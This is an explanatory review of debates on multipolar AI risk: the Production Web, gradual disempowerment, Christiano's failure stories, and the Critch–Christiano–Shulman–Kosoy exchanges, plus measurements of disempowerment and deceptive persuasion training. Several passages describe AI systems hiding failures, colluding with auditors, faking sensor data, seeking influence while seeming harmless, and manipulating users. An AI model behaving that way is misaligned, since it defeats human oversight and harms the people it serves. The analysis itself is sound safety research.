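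The categories are less clear-cut when several states are involved. In Flash War, Country A's system considered alone is a state weapon and belongs to type 6. But if the technology is taken to include both countries' systems, which react to each other, then no unified group created it and the war belongs to type 1. Only the second classification draws attention to the relationship between the countries.

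The 2023 version of the Production Web differs from the 2021 versions in two main ways. The firms learn their objectives by imitating human business leaders, so they pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and social status instead of production alone. The ending is also more open. Humanity has to decide when and how to shut the web down by force. At best it succeeds but causes decades of economic disruption and possibly famine, and at worst it fights the firms or dies before it can organise a defence. If people can still stop the web by acting together, it is not prepotent, and the 2023 story illustrates the failure to coordinate that ARCHES had set aside.

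Critch and Russell use two comparisons to show how an industry that people created could become hard to stop. Oil companies have interfered with their own regulation in many countries. Certain ants that feed on acacia trees eventually lose the ability to digest anything else, so they have to protect the trees to survive. An AI industry could have similar political influence and also make people dependent on it, and it might act much faster than oil companies do.

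Critch and Russell want governments to regulate algorithms much as they regulate food. The amount of lead in one meal may be too small to notice, but lead accumulates over the years, so regulators test food before anybody falls ill. Critch and Russell also want governments to make companies report their use of computing power, as companies already do with their use of money. Because audits of individual companies could miss harms that arise only from interactions between companies, they also want an institution that monitors how algorithms interact around the world and regularly assesses whether humanity could still shut down or redirect them. They think this would require a new discipline that draws on control theory, economics, law and political theory.

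This is more specific than anything in the 2021 post, but it faces the same obstacle as the regulators in version 1c. Critch and Russell themselves warn that rules adopted in only some places may move harmful algorithms elsewhere rather than stop them.

### Gradual disempowerment

In all these stories, governments and the public fail to protect people, mostly because they are too slow or cannot agree. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, including Krueger, 2025) adds a different reason, that institutions may stop needing people.

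Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state serve human interests fairly well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, for instance by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, and the systems cannot run without human work and thought. They think the importance of this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. If AI replaces people in most roles, the dependence ends and deliberate steering becomes less effective. A strike, for example, achieves little if the employer does not need the strikers.

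Most people have money because somebody needs their labour. Kulveit and colleagues estimate that labour has received about 60% of American output for over a century. If AI does the work, that income goes elsewhere unless governments redistribute it. People might remain rich in absolute terms but lose influence over what the economy produces, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs in an apparently wealthy economy. The shift could start before AI can do the work, because firms and students have less reason to invest in skills they expect AI to replace.

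Kulveit and colleagues describe culture as a competition between ideas, some of which benefit the people who hold them while others exploit human weaknesses. Until now, even a very harmful ideology has needed living followers, and a community it ruined usually lost out to others. This limit disappears if AI systems can create and spread ideas among themselves. A small early example is Sydney, an unstable and sometimes manipulative personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then make other companies' models behave similarly. Sydney did little harm, but Kulveit and colleagues see it as a piece of culture that spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

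States need citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Suppose a school programme costs 10 and raises its pupils' future wages by 40. At a tax rate of 30%, the government gets 12 back, so even a selfish government has a reason to pay for it. If AI reduces the wage gain to 10, the government gets back only 3, and the programme depends on the government's goodwill. Soldiers and police can also refuse orders, as Petrov in effect did when he did not treat the warning as real. A government whose security forces were mostly machines would have less to fear from such refusals, and could use AI surveillance to stop protests before they grew.

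Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on one system to correct another may only move the problem. If the state taxes AI companies and shares the money, for instance, citizens who live on those payments lose their economic power over the state, which gains economic power over them. Companies that profit from automation can also use their profits to influence politics and public opinion.

This argument needs fewer special assumptions than the Production Web does. It does not require machines to form a self-sufficient economy before people start to lose influence, or AI systems to seek power. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch and Russell's summary of the Production Web as a match for their own scenario. They also quote a 2024 post in which Critch gave a 50% chance, on top of other risks from AI, that humanity will gradually hand over control and die out as a result. He placed most of that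 probability in the 2030s.

The last step, from lost influence to extinction, is the least developed. Kulveit and colleagues reason that people need a substantial share of the world's resources and might not keep it without power. But they would count a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that the loss is permanent only if people have no realistic way to restore their influence. People can depend on AI without meeting this condition, since they often delegate decisions and keep the ability to change the rules.

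Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process. They propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the share of popular content that people create, and the complexity of legislation. They also suggest mandatory human oversight, taxes on AI revenue, faster democratic procedures, and AI delegates that argue for their users' interests. They expect limits on AI influence to be mostly stopgaps, because a country that gives up the economic benefits may lose ground to countries that don't.

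### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that these scenarios treat people as spectators. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the danger worse but neglect feedback that would slow it. Groups that lose their jobs or freedom would organise against AI, and groups whose income depended on AI would defend it. He cites the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers whose 2023 strike included demands for protection from AI. Many of the workers at risk today are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising.

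He also doubts that the process would look the same everywhere. The European Union's welfare systems and labour laws might absorb job losses that cause unrest in the United States, while the Chinese government could control the technology and the public debate about it. He expects many possible futures. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect transformative AI, perhaps before it arrives.

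This is a fair criticism of any claim that disempowerment is the natural result of current trends, but it is weaker as a claim that Kulveit and colleagues ignored resistance. They discuss strikes, protests, revolution and regulation, and give reasons why each might lose its force. Jedlička's historical examples are also mixed, since he acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Timing may determine whether resistance works. Workers who strike while companies still need them have far more power than workers who wait until they have been replaced, and the same is true of citizens and armies.

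They might wait partly because slow changes attract little attention. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario in which governments keep rushing to help industries in visible trouble while people's economic role shrinks unnoticed. Elections continue, but representatives approve AI recommendations that nobody understands well enough to challenge.

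*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing AI use before governments lose their reason to care about citizens. To show the urgency, it cites states that depend on oil revenue, and says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman are in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries. They are better evidence for relative disempowerment, because their rulers give citizens considerable material benefits but little political power.

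*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues instead that the process would start in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It points to social media algorithms that radicalise politics and change election results, although researchers still disagree about the size of these effects.

### Models and measurements in 2026

Economists and computer scientists have begun to turn parts of the story into models. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models an economy in which people decide what they want, machines do the work, and a shrinking group of overworked humans checks the results. As unchecked work accumulates, this may become a "Hollow Economy", with high measured output and little real benefit. Using AI to check AI can make the problem worse when both have the same blind spots. The mechanism resembles the Production Web's unreadable accounts,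 but the model also includes three forces that could prevent the decline, including the development of tools that summarise what AI agents are doing in a form experts can check.

A basic difficulty is to define disempowerment precisely. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that even the military part of the problem still lacks a formal framework that does this. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a definition for one person with an AI adviser:

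disempowerment = value the person could reach alone − expected value with the adviser

Both values use the person's original preferences. If she could have reached 10 alone and can expect 7 after long reliance on the adviser, her disempowerment is 3. If the adviser leaves her better off, the number is negative. The model does not extend to whole societies. It also leaves out the possibility that the adviser changes what she wants, which is a large part of Kulveit and colleagues' worry about culture.

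The largest measurement, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), also concerns individuals. Two of its four authors had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The study used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements or lead them to act against their own values. Losing a skill was not enough by itself, so someone who navigates by GPS instead of the stars would not count as disempowered.

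Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, or under 1,500 in the sample. In some, Claude confirmed users' elaborate theories that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages and told users when to send them. The study mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next, but some users returned to say they regretted sending a message that did not sound like them.

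Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favorably than average, so a company that trains its models on such ratings could make the problem worse. These conversations also became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, but a change in who sends feedback could explain it.

The study connects its findings to the larger scenario through competition. Before AI replaces people outright, people who work with AI will probably compete with people who work alone. If the teams with AI win because they are faster, but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want while humans still nominally do it. The study does not test whether this is happening. Its measure would also not detect the opposite case, in which people understand their situation and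 act on their own values but no longer have any influence over the institutions around them.

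## The opposing view: aligning each system to its user removes most of the risk

In comments on Critch's posts of 2020 and 2021, Paul Christiano, Vanessa Kosoy and Carl Shulman argued that the machines in his stories were simply misaligned. All three accept that many people will use many AI systems and that rivalry can make this dangerous. But they think rivalry does most of its harm by pushing people to deploy systems that do not really serve them. If so, aligning each system to its user would remove most of the danger.

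Neither Shulman nor Christiano claims that aligning each system to its user would remove all of the risk. Shulman wrote of eliminating "a supermajority of the risk". Christiano believed that AI progress creates or worsens many existential risks besides misalignment, though he thought intent alignment would be enough to prevent the Production Web.

### Christiano's stories of failure

Christiano described a similar world two years before Critch did. His *What failure looks like* (2019) outlines two ways society could lose control, which he considered the most important problems if people fail to solve intent alignment.

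In one scenario, the problem starts with measurement. It is easier to train AI to reduce reported crime than to reduce actual crime, because reports can be counted. A police force that uses such a system may at first get fewer complaints because it does its job better, but later because the system hides failures and intimidates people who complain. Company profits and politicians' approval ratings can diverge from what people want in the same way. For a while people notice and choose better measures, but eventually the world becomes so complicated that they need AI to do this for them, and that AI also pursues something easy to measure. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily.

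Christiano's other scenario starts with systems that seek influence for its own sake. Training keeps whatever performs well, and performing well helps such a system gain influence. Tests may not expose it, because its best strategy is to seem harmless. These systems remain useful until people could no longer recover if many of them failed at once. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack sets off a cascade of failures, and people cannot get rid of the systems afterwards. Christiano thought this could happen inside one computer or across a whole economy of interacting agents, so he had considered the possibility that danger could build up between systems.

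Christiano wrote *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) a few months before Critch's 2021 post reminded him to publish it. Outer alignment means the training objective matches what the designers want. In the story, AI runs factories, investments and armies that people no longer understand, so people judge the AI by its results. The early failures are easy to recognise. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, a factory colludes with its auditors to report false revenue, and drones in a war game let the enemy take a city as long as the messages coming out of it look cheerful.

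People respond sensibly by penalising systems for any fraud that comes to light later, installing more cameras and auditing the auditors. But this trains the systems to make sure nobody ever reports a problem. Eventually, machines also build and maintain the sensors. These machines disable the sensors, replace the recorded data with good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

Rivalry matters in this story too, because the United States cannot halt the process alone without becoming militarily irrelevant. But Christiano described every machine in it as misaligned. Each one looks for plans that people will approve of in hindsight, whether or not they keep people safe. An aligned watchdog would have told people how the sensors might fail and what they could do about it. Christiano stressed that no machine was trying to help people but failing because of its interactions with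 the others.

His story assumes that alignment is harder and society copes better than he expected, and it ends worse than he expected. He placed it at around the 10th to 20th percentile on each count and did not offer it as a forecast. Rohin Shah found it very similar to the Production Web and thought that fixing either alignment or coordination would make both stories implausible. If Shah is right, we cannot tell from the stories alone which diagnosis is better.

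In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano describes much the same setting, with many fast, expert AI systems making the world hard for people to understand. He adds that people currently have to understand a field quite well to apply AI to it, but that AI may take over this work too.

### Aligned AI in existing institutions

In a comment on Critch's 2020 post, Christiano begins his case for alignment by arguing that AI systems may try to do things nobody wants, which would be very bad if they were much more competent than people. He argues that developers can reduce this risk if they can better control what their systems try to do.

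He then named two ways in which society could move from one-to-one alignment to a world of many people and many systems:

- Organisations can use the same methods as individuals. People already know how to form companies and governments, and these can direct aligned AI as they now direct employees.
- AI systems can represent people in existing institutions. A tenant's system could negotiate the rent with the landlord's, and a voter's system could read a 900-page bill and explain how it would affect her.

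Critch feared that society would become too complicated for people to hold the economy accountable. Christiano replied that people would then need AI that represents their interests in understanding and changing society, and that building it is itself a problem of aligning one AI system with one user. He agreed that current laws might be inadequate, but expected people with better advice to improve them. He considered improving institutions in advance one of the most important things anyone could do.

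He also disputed Critch's suspicion that using aligned AI to make the world safer amounts to taking it over. Aligned systems could, for example, help rivals negotiate and draft agreements.

This case is persuasive where institutions already work and people have some power within them, but weaker for people with little to bargain with. The charity that two firms shut out of a conference centre could use its own assistant to look for another venue or campaign for fairer booking rules, but it would still lack the firms' money. Christiano's two routes also assume that shareholders and voters keep their rights once companies and states no longer need their work, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

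### Kosoy's three outcomes

Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, framed the disagreement as a question about the relative speed of three kinds of progress: in AI capability, in "atomic" alignment of one system with one user, and in "social" alignment of all systems together with society. She described three possible outcomes, depending on which kinds of alignment keep pace with capability.

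| Outcome | Atomic alignment | Social alignment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Falls behind | Not reached | The future contains almost nothing that people value |
| B | Keeps up | Falls behind | A small minority gains absolute power and abuses it, perhaps after wars between factions |
| C | Keeps up | Keeps up | A good future for everyone |

She ranked C above B and B above A, though she could imagine versions of B that are worse than A. Where researchers should put their effort then depends on several parameters:

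- How fast each kind of alignment would advance by default. If companies will solve atomic alignment in time anyway, social alignment deserves the effort.
- How hard each kind is. Atomic alignment deserves priority if it will take a long time and social alignment becomes easy afterwards.
- How far progress in one depends on the other. Some work on social alignment may have to wait for results in atomic alignment.
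- How bad outcome B would be for people outside the elite. The more bearable it is, the more important it becomes to avoid A.

Kosoy read Critch as arguing that social alignment should be the main focus. She was not convinced and asked for more detailed arguments about these parameters. Her model shows that two people can agree about all three outcomes and still choose different work. But it has no obvious place for the Production Web, in which nobody gets what they want even though, as Critch tells it, the systems serve their users fairly well.

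Christiano questioned outcome B itself. He asked why methods that align AI with a person would fail for a company acting for its shareholders or a government acting for its citizens. He also asked why a group that had gained far more power than everyone else would choose to use researchers' methods for sharing it.

Kosoy answered that the most natural way to reach outcome C was "direct democracy" AI, which collects everyone's wishes and combines them fairly. Christiano thought this unlikely, and probably undesirable if it meant replacing the state with an AI system's procedure. Kosoy replied that much depends on how strongly capability rises with investment. If very powerful AI requires an enormous investment, there may be one dominant system, which must either be democratic by design or have very secure rules about who can use it. If the advantages of scale are somewhat smaller, there may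 be many powerful systems, though far fewer than people, and they must be good at coordinating with each other.

If scale brings little advantage, everybody can have a capable personal system. Even in this case, which sounds the safest, Kosoy expected a free market to lead to outcome B, because companies and governments could use their wealth to buy more AI until everyone else became irrelevant. She thought regulation to spread AI widely might be the only remedy, and compared such regulation to the state's monopoly on violence. She was less confident in existing institutions on this point than Christiano was.

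After reading the 2021 stories, she agreed with him that the systems in them were misaligned in the usual sense. She also suggested that solving atomic alignment might largely solve cooperation too. Users could ask their aligned systems to design more cooperative successors, and a system would have a reason to change itself if there was even a small chance that others would do the same.

The two firms that compete for conference rooms show how this could work. Each firm gets 1 if both hoard rooms and 3 if both hold back. Suppose one firm's assistant converts to a program that holds back only when it can verify that its rival will too. It still gets 1 against an ordinary hoarder, because it hoards as well, but it gets 3 against another converted assistant. If the chance that the rival has converted is q, converting raises the expected payoff by 2q, which is 0.1 even if q is only 5%. This works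 only if that gain exceeds any loss from converting and the assistants can verify each other's behaviour, which today's models cannot do. Kosoy said that these questions definitely needed more research.

### A few governments with honest advisers

Shulman's argument, from the same 2021 discussion, is about who has the power to stop a disaster. He put output at more than $20 trillion for the United States, more than $40 trillion for the United States, its NATO allies and Japan combined, and more than $14 trillion for China, out of a world total of more than $130 trillion. By these figures, the allies and China together produced about 42% of world output. The world total seems to be adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries while the other figures are not, and at market exchange rates the share would be well over half. Shulman added that the AI and computing industries were even more concentrated.

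These governments regulate companies and have invaded small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. They have also avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. Suppose their leaders have AI advisers that are at least honest with them. If uncontrolled competition is about to kill everyone, the advisers will warn the leaders that they will die too. The advisers can also help officials detect and suppress an AI company that tries to overthrow the government. The few governments that matter can negotiate with one another, and they are rich enough to accept slower growth and still stay ahead of everyone else.

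Shulman expected leaders to treat the risk of extinction from AI more like nuclear war than like climate change, where each country bears the cost of its own emissions cuts and shares the benefit with the world. That is plausible if extinction is close and would come suddenly. It is less plausible for the slow versions of the Production Web, in which the public receives cheap goods for years before anything goes wrong. It does not apply to Kosoy's outcome B, because leaders who expect to belong to the elite have no reason to fear for their lives.

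He acknowledged that the situation could change if AI allowed tiny firms or countries to match the great powers in AI capabilities or weapons of mass destruction before the leading powers could prevent it.

In 2026 the most advanced AI was still concentrated in the three leading American companies. Proposals for international control suggest that inspectors could track computing power, relying on the fact that very few firms can make the most advanced chips. The June order to Anthropic showed that a government can quickly restrain a leading company, which supports another part of Shulman's argument. Negotiation between a few governments is also still being proposed. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo discusses how the United States and China could agree to slow AI development.

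However, open models have made Shulman's exception more relevant. The great powers keep their lead as long as open models trail the best closed ones, but even a trailing model could help someone build a dangerous weapon.

### Critch's estimates

Critch asked Shulman how confident he was that American and Chinese cultures would not race to the bottom. As of 2021, Critch himself saw at least a 10% chance this century that two or more cultures would each gradually give up control over their technology and its safety until humans involuntarily went extinct. He put the chance of a unipolar takeover at about 3% at most. He had lowered both estimates significantly over the previous three years or so, because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss bad outcomes and governments had begun to press for regulation.

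He also doubted that leaders would notice in time. He imagined part of one society coming to value growth above everything else, in a shift too subtle for the leaders of either side to call a meeting. Each later step gives only a small advantage, but the advantages accumulate.

Shulman agreed that a disaster might involve software from more than one company or country, but he thought the most likely disasters still involved misalignment. One party might release a dangerous system that outcompeted safer ones because its makers spent nothing on alignment, or a flaw in one leading company's software might spread to everyone who used it. Critch's figures are based on the number of parties involved, so they cannot show how much of his 10% would remain if every system served its user well.

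On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano guessed that the possibility of failing to align AI makes the future 10% to 20% worse in expectation, and that a complete failure would destroy close to 100% of its value. The 10% to 20% estimate includes outcomes that people survive, so it is not directly comparable with Critch's. It shows that general optimism about AI was not the reason Christiano disagreed with Critch.

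Critch's 10% was a minimum, and it was far below the 50% he gave in 2024.

### When good advice is not enough

Shulman thought governments could behave badly even with honest advice. In 2021 he wrote that the United States and China might well wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, though he thought they probably would not. Christiano also agreed that aligning a system does not guarantee that it will bargain successfully.

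In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman said that slowing down would clearly benefit every government if spreading the most dangerous period of AI progress over a few years instead of a few months would avert a 10% risk of catastrophe. But he said governments might not notice the risk, or might disagree about its size. They might also cooperate until the risk seems to be 1% or 0.1%, then round it to zero and start racing again. Ten independent decisions to accept a 1% risk add up to a risk of almost 10%.

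Shulman therefore wanted experiments that would reveal whether AI systems were planning to seize power. Clear evidence that they were would make each government more worried and lead it to expect its rivals to be worried too. Governments could then build trust through repeated dealings and mutual inspection.

By 2024 he was putting more weight on whether rivals could trust the same advice. He told the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that this might be "a potentially absolutely critical linchpin". Such trust would require each side to check for itself that a system was honest. Left-wing and right-wing computer scientists could separately train models to predict events accurately, then examine the models' inner workings to find what they treat as true. If both groups got the same answers, voters who didn't understand the details would have a reason to believe them, and a politician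 who ignored the advice could less easily escape blame.

However, users in Sharma and colleagues' study rated potentially disempowering conversations favourably, so leaders may not choose the most honest adviser.

In the same interview, Shulman moved furthest from simple obedience when he argued that automated forces must be able to refuse illegal orders, as human soldiers are required to do. He said they must also resist illegal attempts to reprogram them, because otherwise a general planning a coup could remove the safeguard first. Machines that faithfully obeyed this general would be perfectly aligned with their user and could still end a democracy.

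Shulman wanted institutions to ensure that the motives given to such machines reflect many interests and factions. He suggested that changing these motives should require broad support, perhaps a supermajority, and that countries might need to hold elections more often when technology is changing very fast. He still considered solving alignment essential, since rules about whose values a machine should follow are useless if nobody can make it follow them. But deciding how rival factions should share control of one army is a problem of many principals, the kind Critch and Krueger wanted researchers to work on in advance.

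## Can systems that each serve their user still add up to disaster?

Critch thought companies could cause human extinction with AI systems that kept their owners fairly satisfied at every step. Christiano thought any system that took part would be badly misaligned with its owners. They debated this in the comments under Critch's 2021 post, mostly by discussing an imaginary automated chief executive.

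### The automated chief executive

Christiano asked how a firm in the Production Web could stop benefiting its shareholders if every machine in it aimed to benefit them. An aligned firm would also automate, trade with other automated firms and match their efficiency, but it would use its wealth as its owners wished. If food and oxygen ran short, its chief executive would work as hard to secure them as to secure electricity for its factories. If the chief executive saw that all the firms were heading for an outcome none of them wanted, it would tell the board.

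Critch replied with a more detailed story. At first, the automated chief executive regularly meets the board for what Critch calls "alignment check-ins", and the directors' comments keep its decisions close to what they want. These meetings make the firm slow and uncompetitive, so the board tells the system more and more often to act without checking in. The system may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the directors tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop skipping check-ins, but they never agree to stop together, and Critch hints that competition law is one obstacle.

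Critch considered this chief executive highly aligned, because it keeps the board happy with its decisions given the competition, and because the board did tell it to go faster. Christiano considered it a central example of the misalignment that research should prevent. If developers put existing methods in charge of a company without making any progress on alignment, he would expect the system to keep its owners content from day to day while moving further from what they really wanted. He compared it to someone who takes your belongings and returns them only if you check every day.

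An invented example shows where the two views differ. Suppose the firm can raise its profit by 2% by pumping groundwater from under a city, which would exhaust the supply in 20 years. The directors live there and would refuse, but they no longer hold meetings. A chief executive that understands their wishes and cares about them will leave the water alone without having to ask. Now suppose a rival will pump the water if this firm doesn't. Refusing would lose the firm that extra profit without saving the water, so even directors who still met might reluctantly agree to pump. Better alignment is enough to save the water only if there is no rival. Otherwise, the firms also need an agreement or a law, though an aligned chief executive could warn the board and help negotiate one.

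### Alignment by degrees

Part of the dispute is over what "aligned" means. Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree, because he expected research to make systems more aligned but never perfectly so. He thought Christiano was treating it as a yes-or-no property. Christiano was willing to talk about degrees, but he thought the machines in the story would score very low, because they know they could do much better for their owners and don't care. Critch, in turn, was willing to call the firms misaligned. He described the web as a whole as misaligned with human culture, while each part served the people who dealt with it well enough that they let it continue.

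So they could agree on what to call the machines at the end of the story, but they still disagreed about how a system that had served its owners well under supervision would behave unsupervised. Another commenter thought this might depend on what a check-in involves. If one team can do it in a couple of days, the system is only slightly misaligned, and the board is giving up an easy safeguard. If it takes a large share of the effort that training did, the system was never close to aligned. The commenter guessed that Christiano expected check-ins to become much harder as AI became more capable, while Critch expected them to stay fairly easy but become too slow for a competitive market.

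The answer affects what people should do. If Critch is right, people might live safely with imperfect systems for a long time by reducing competitive pressure and keeping up strong oversight, an approach one commenter called "safety via constant vigilance". But in Christiano's own story, in which machines end up faking the sensor data, people try constant vigilance and it works for a while before failing disastrously.

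Christiano also assumed that firms aim to benefit their shareholders. One reader objected that they mostly aim to raise their share price instead. Someone might own shares in a company that becomes more valuable by poisoning the town where they live, or in two competitors, one of which gains a little by destroying the other. A chief executive that faithfully maximised the share price could therefore leave the company's shareholders worse off.

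Misalignment sometimes explains only part of a failure. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* quotes an example by the researcher Katja Grace, in which AI offers a man called Bob a deal that gives him a great business and gives the AI the future. The deal is bad for everyone else, and it requires both an AI system with values of its own and Bob's willingness to accept, so misalignment and misuse are both to blame.

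### Honest advisers who start a war

Showing that loyal AI systems are not enough to prevent disaster requires an example in which the systems are loyal. One commenter proposed a version of Flash War that comes close. Two governments hand over most of their military decisions to AI advisers because they wrongly believe the advisers are extremely competent in military matters. The advisers, trying to help, commit each side to instant retaliation. They tell the leaders and sincerely persuade them that this is the best strategy and will not lead to catastrophe.

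Then something triggers the commitments, and war begins. The leaders don't intervene, either because the war moves too fast or because they believe the advisers will still fight it better than people would. The advisers are bad at bargaining and neither side knows how determined the other is, so the war continues until humanity is extinct or cannot recover.

Shulman doubted that leaders would hand over so much, so irreversibly, to such incompetent systems. He expected any AI powerful enough to launch nuclear weapons without human direction to be reasonably good at forecasting the risk. He accepted that failed bargaining could lead to mutual destruction, but thought this should not surprise anyone, because the AI advisers would give calibrated forecasts. For example, events they gave a 5% chance would happen about 5% of the time.

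The commenter was less sure that leaders could judge the advisers' competence. Leaders might see the systems outperform people in many other fields and wrongly assume the same of war, especially if competition made them eager to deploy. Governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. The commenter added that if leaders did judge correctly, it might be because researchers had already built simulations and other tools to test how AI systems handle conflict. Such tests would be hard to run on one country's adviser alone, since its behaviour in a crisis depends partly on the rival's adviser.

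Shulman's reply is a good reason to doubt this particular story. However, leaders who get calibrated advice may still knowingly accept a small risk of war again and again, so the advice makes a war less surprising but doesn't necessarily prevent it.

### What does it cost to keep human values?

If firms that look after people grow almost as fast as firms that don't, competition will hardly hurt them. In Christiano's example, the average saving rate in the economy is 99%, while one person saves 95% and spends the rest on things she values. He estimated that her share of the world's wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

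The fall is actually smaller if wealth grows at a rate proportional to saving. Let S be the average saving rate, s her own rate and G the factor by which the economy grows. Her wealth then grows by a factor of G^(s/S), so her share changes by

G^(s/S) / G = G^(s/S − 1)

With S = 0.99, s = 0.95 and G = 10,000, this gives

10,000^(−0.0404) ≈ 0.69

She keeps about 69% of her original share. For it to halve, she would have to save only about 91.5%.

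The same formula applies to anything else that slows growth, such as keeping people in control of a firm. The table shows what share the owners keep after the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

| Reduction in the owners' growth rate | Fraction of original share they keep |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.91 |
| 4% (Christiano's example) | 0.69 |
| 7.5% | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.01 |

Competition is therefore a minor problem if human control reduces growth by a few percent, and a serious one if it reduces growth by half. Even then, the owners would be 100 times richer than before, in an economy 10,000 times larger. They could buy many more manufactured goods. But the supply of land and fresh water would not grow with the economy, and if buyers shared these in proportion to their wealth, the owners would get only a hundredth as much as before. People could then be rich in goods and still face what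 Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment.

Christiano thought that keeping people safe and maintaining their current quality of life would cost very little in a rich economy. If output grew 10,000-fold, today's entire output would be 0.01% of the new total. Taxes also typically transfer far more from high savers to low savers than his example requires. Low-tax countries might outgrow the others, but he expected this to happen even more slowly and to matter much less than the seizure of property in wars. He concluded that the pressures Critch described were too weak to matter unless aligning one system with one user turned out to be hard.

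Christiano's example generously assumes a person who saves 95% of her income. He mentioned that the world saves only about 25%, and that power-seeking entities might save nearly everything. If they did, and people kept saving 25%, people's wealth relative to theirs would fall to a thousandth of its starting level by the time theirs had grown 10,000-fold. He did not think Critch had this savings advantage in mind. Aligned AI could also help people invest more, though this would do little for those who had lost their wages and owned nothing.

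How much human control slows a firm's growth may depend on how well aligned its AI systems are. Suppose that a firm takes one day to negotiate each deal and a person takes another day to approve it, and that growth depends only on the number of deals. A firm that drops approval then grows twice as fast as one that keeps it, as in the last row of the table. If people trust their firm's system enough to require approval for only one deal in ten, the average deal takes 1.1 days. The firm then grows only about 9% more slowly than a firm with no checks, and it keeps about 43% of its share instead of the 1% it would keep if people approved every deal.

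This is roughly Christiano's view, since he thought any harm would come mainly from problems with alignment. Critch expected much of the harm to come from failures to coordinate, which would remain even if every firm's system understood its owners well.

### Values that spread by imitation

Critch agreed that supporting people would take very few resources in the long run, but he worried that in the early years of advanced AI, groups that cared only about power might quickly outcompete others. In his example, a growth-obsessed subculture spreads within one society partly because outsiders who want more influence often find it easiest to imitate the subculture's firms or invest in them. The subculture also has an incentive to persuade everyone else that it will not take over.

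Critch drew on an argument by Wei Dai, a writer on AI and decision theory, that groups with unified values might outcompete groups with mixed values because they coordinate better. Critch thought a simple goal like gaining power would have this advantage over values that are harder to express, such as wanting people to have good relationships with their children.

In this story, the subculture's technology is aligned with its users, but the users have goals that endanger humanity. The story is therefore harder to dismiss as ordinary misalignment than the one about the chief executive.

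Christiano asked why the subculture had been better at gaining influence, since people who care about human flourishing can also invest their money to gain influence later. He also doubted that growth-minded firms in rival countries would help each other, because an American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with Chinese competitors would do worse than one that charged for them, and charging would also benefit the United States. Critch answered that two monopolies might still agree to charge each other less if both gained from it. He then said he would try to turn the main confusions into a new post, so the question remained open.

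Christiano's savings example does not include imitation, which could spread a practice much faster than differences in growth would. Suppose that 1,000 firms keep their check-ins, which reduces their growth rate by 4%, in an economy that grows by 3% a year. After 20 years, slower growth alone would reduce their share of the economy by about 2%. But if a tenth of the firms that still had check-ins dropped them each year to copy their rivals, only about 120 of the 1,000 would still have them. Firms can also copy good practices, and a law could stop them from copying dangerous ones.

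### Training models to win

Small-scale experiments with language models can test parts of this argument. How much each experiment supports Critch depends on whether its models behaved well individually.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts under explicit instructions to stay truthful. Another language model played 20 audience members with different personalities, who chose between two versions of each text. El and Zou then trained the models on the versions that most of the audience preferred and, in one variant, also trained the models to predict what the audience would think.

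The trained models generally became more persuasive, and harmful content increased in nine of ten comparisons. The share of Qwen's social media posts that contained disinformation rose by 189%, from 1.66% to 4.79%. In the one exception, Llama's share fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Llama's persuasiveness also carried over to a human audience, who preferred the trained model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

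The paper's abstract overstates one effect. It links a 6.3% increase in sales to a 14% increase in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% increased deceptive marketing by only 5.7%, from 2.28% of sales pitches to 2.41%.

Both models produced some harmful content before the training, and the training mostly made each of them worse. Someone could find this change by testing one model at a time. The experiment therefore fits Shulman's view that competition does most of its harm by putting misaligned systems into use. It also supports Critch's claim that competition can reduce alignment, since the training made the models less truthful even though their instructions told them to be truthful.

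### Cheating that spreads through a team

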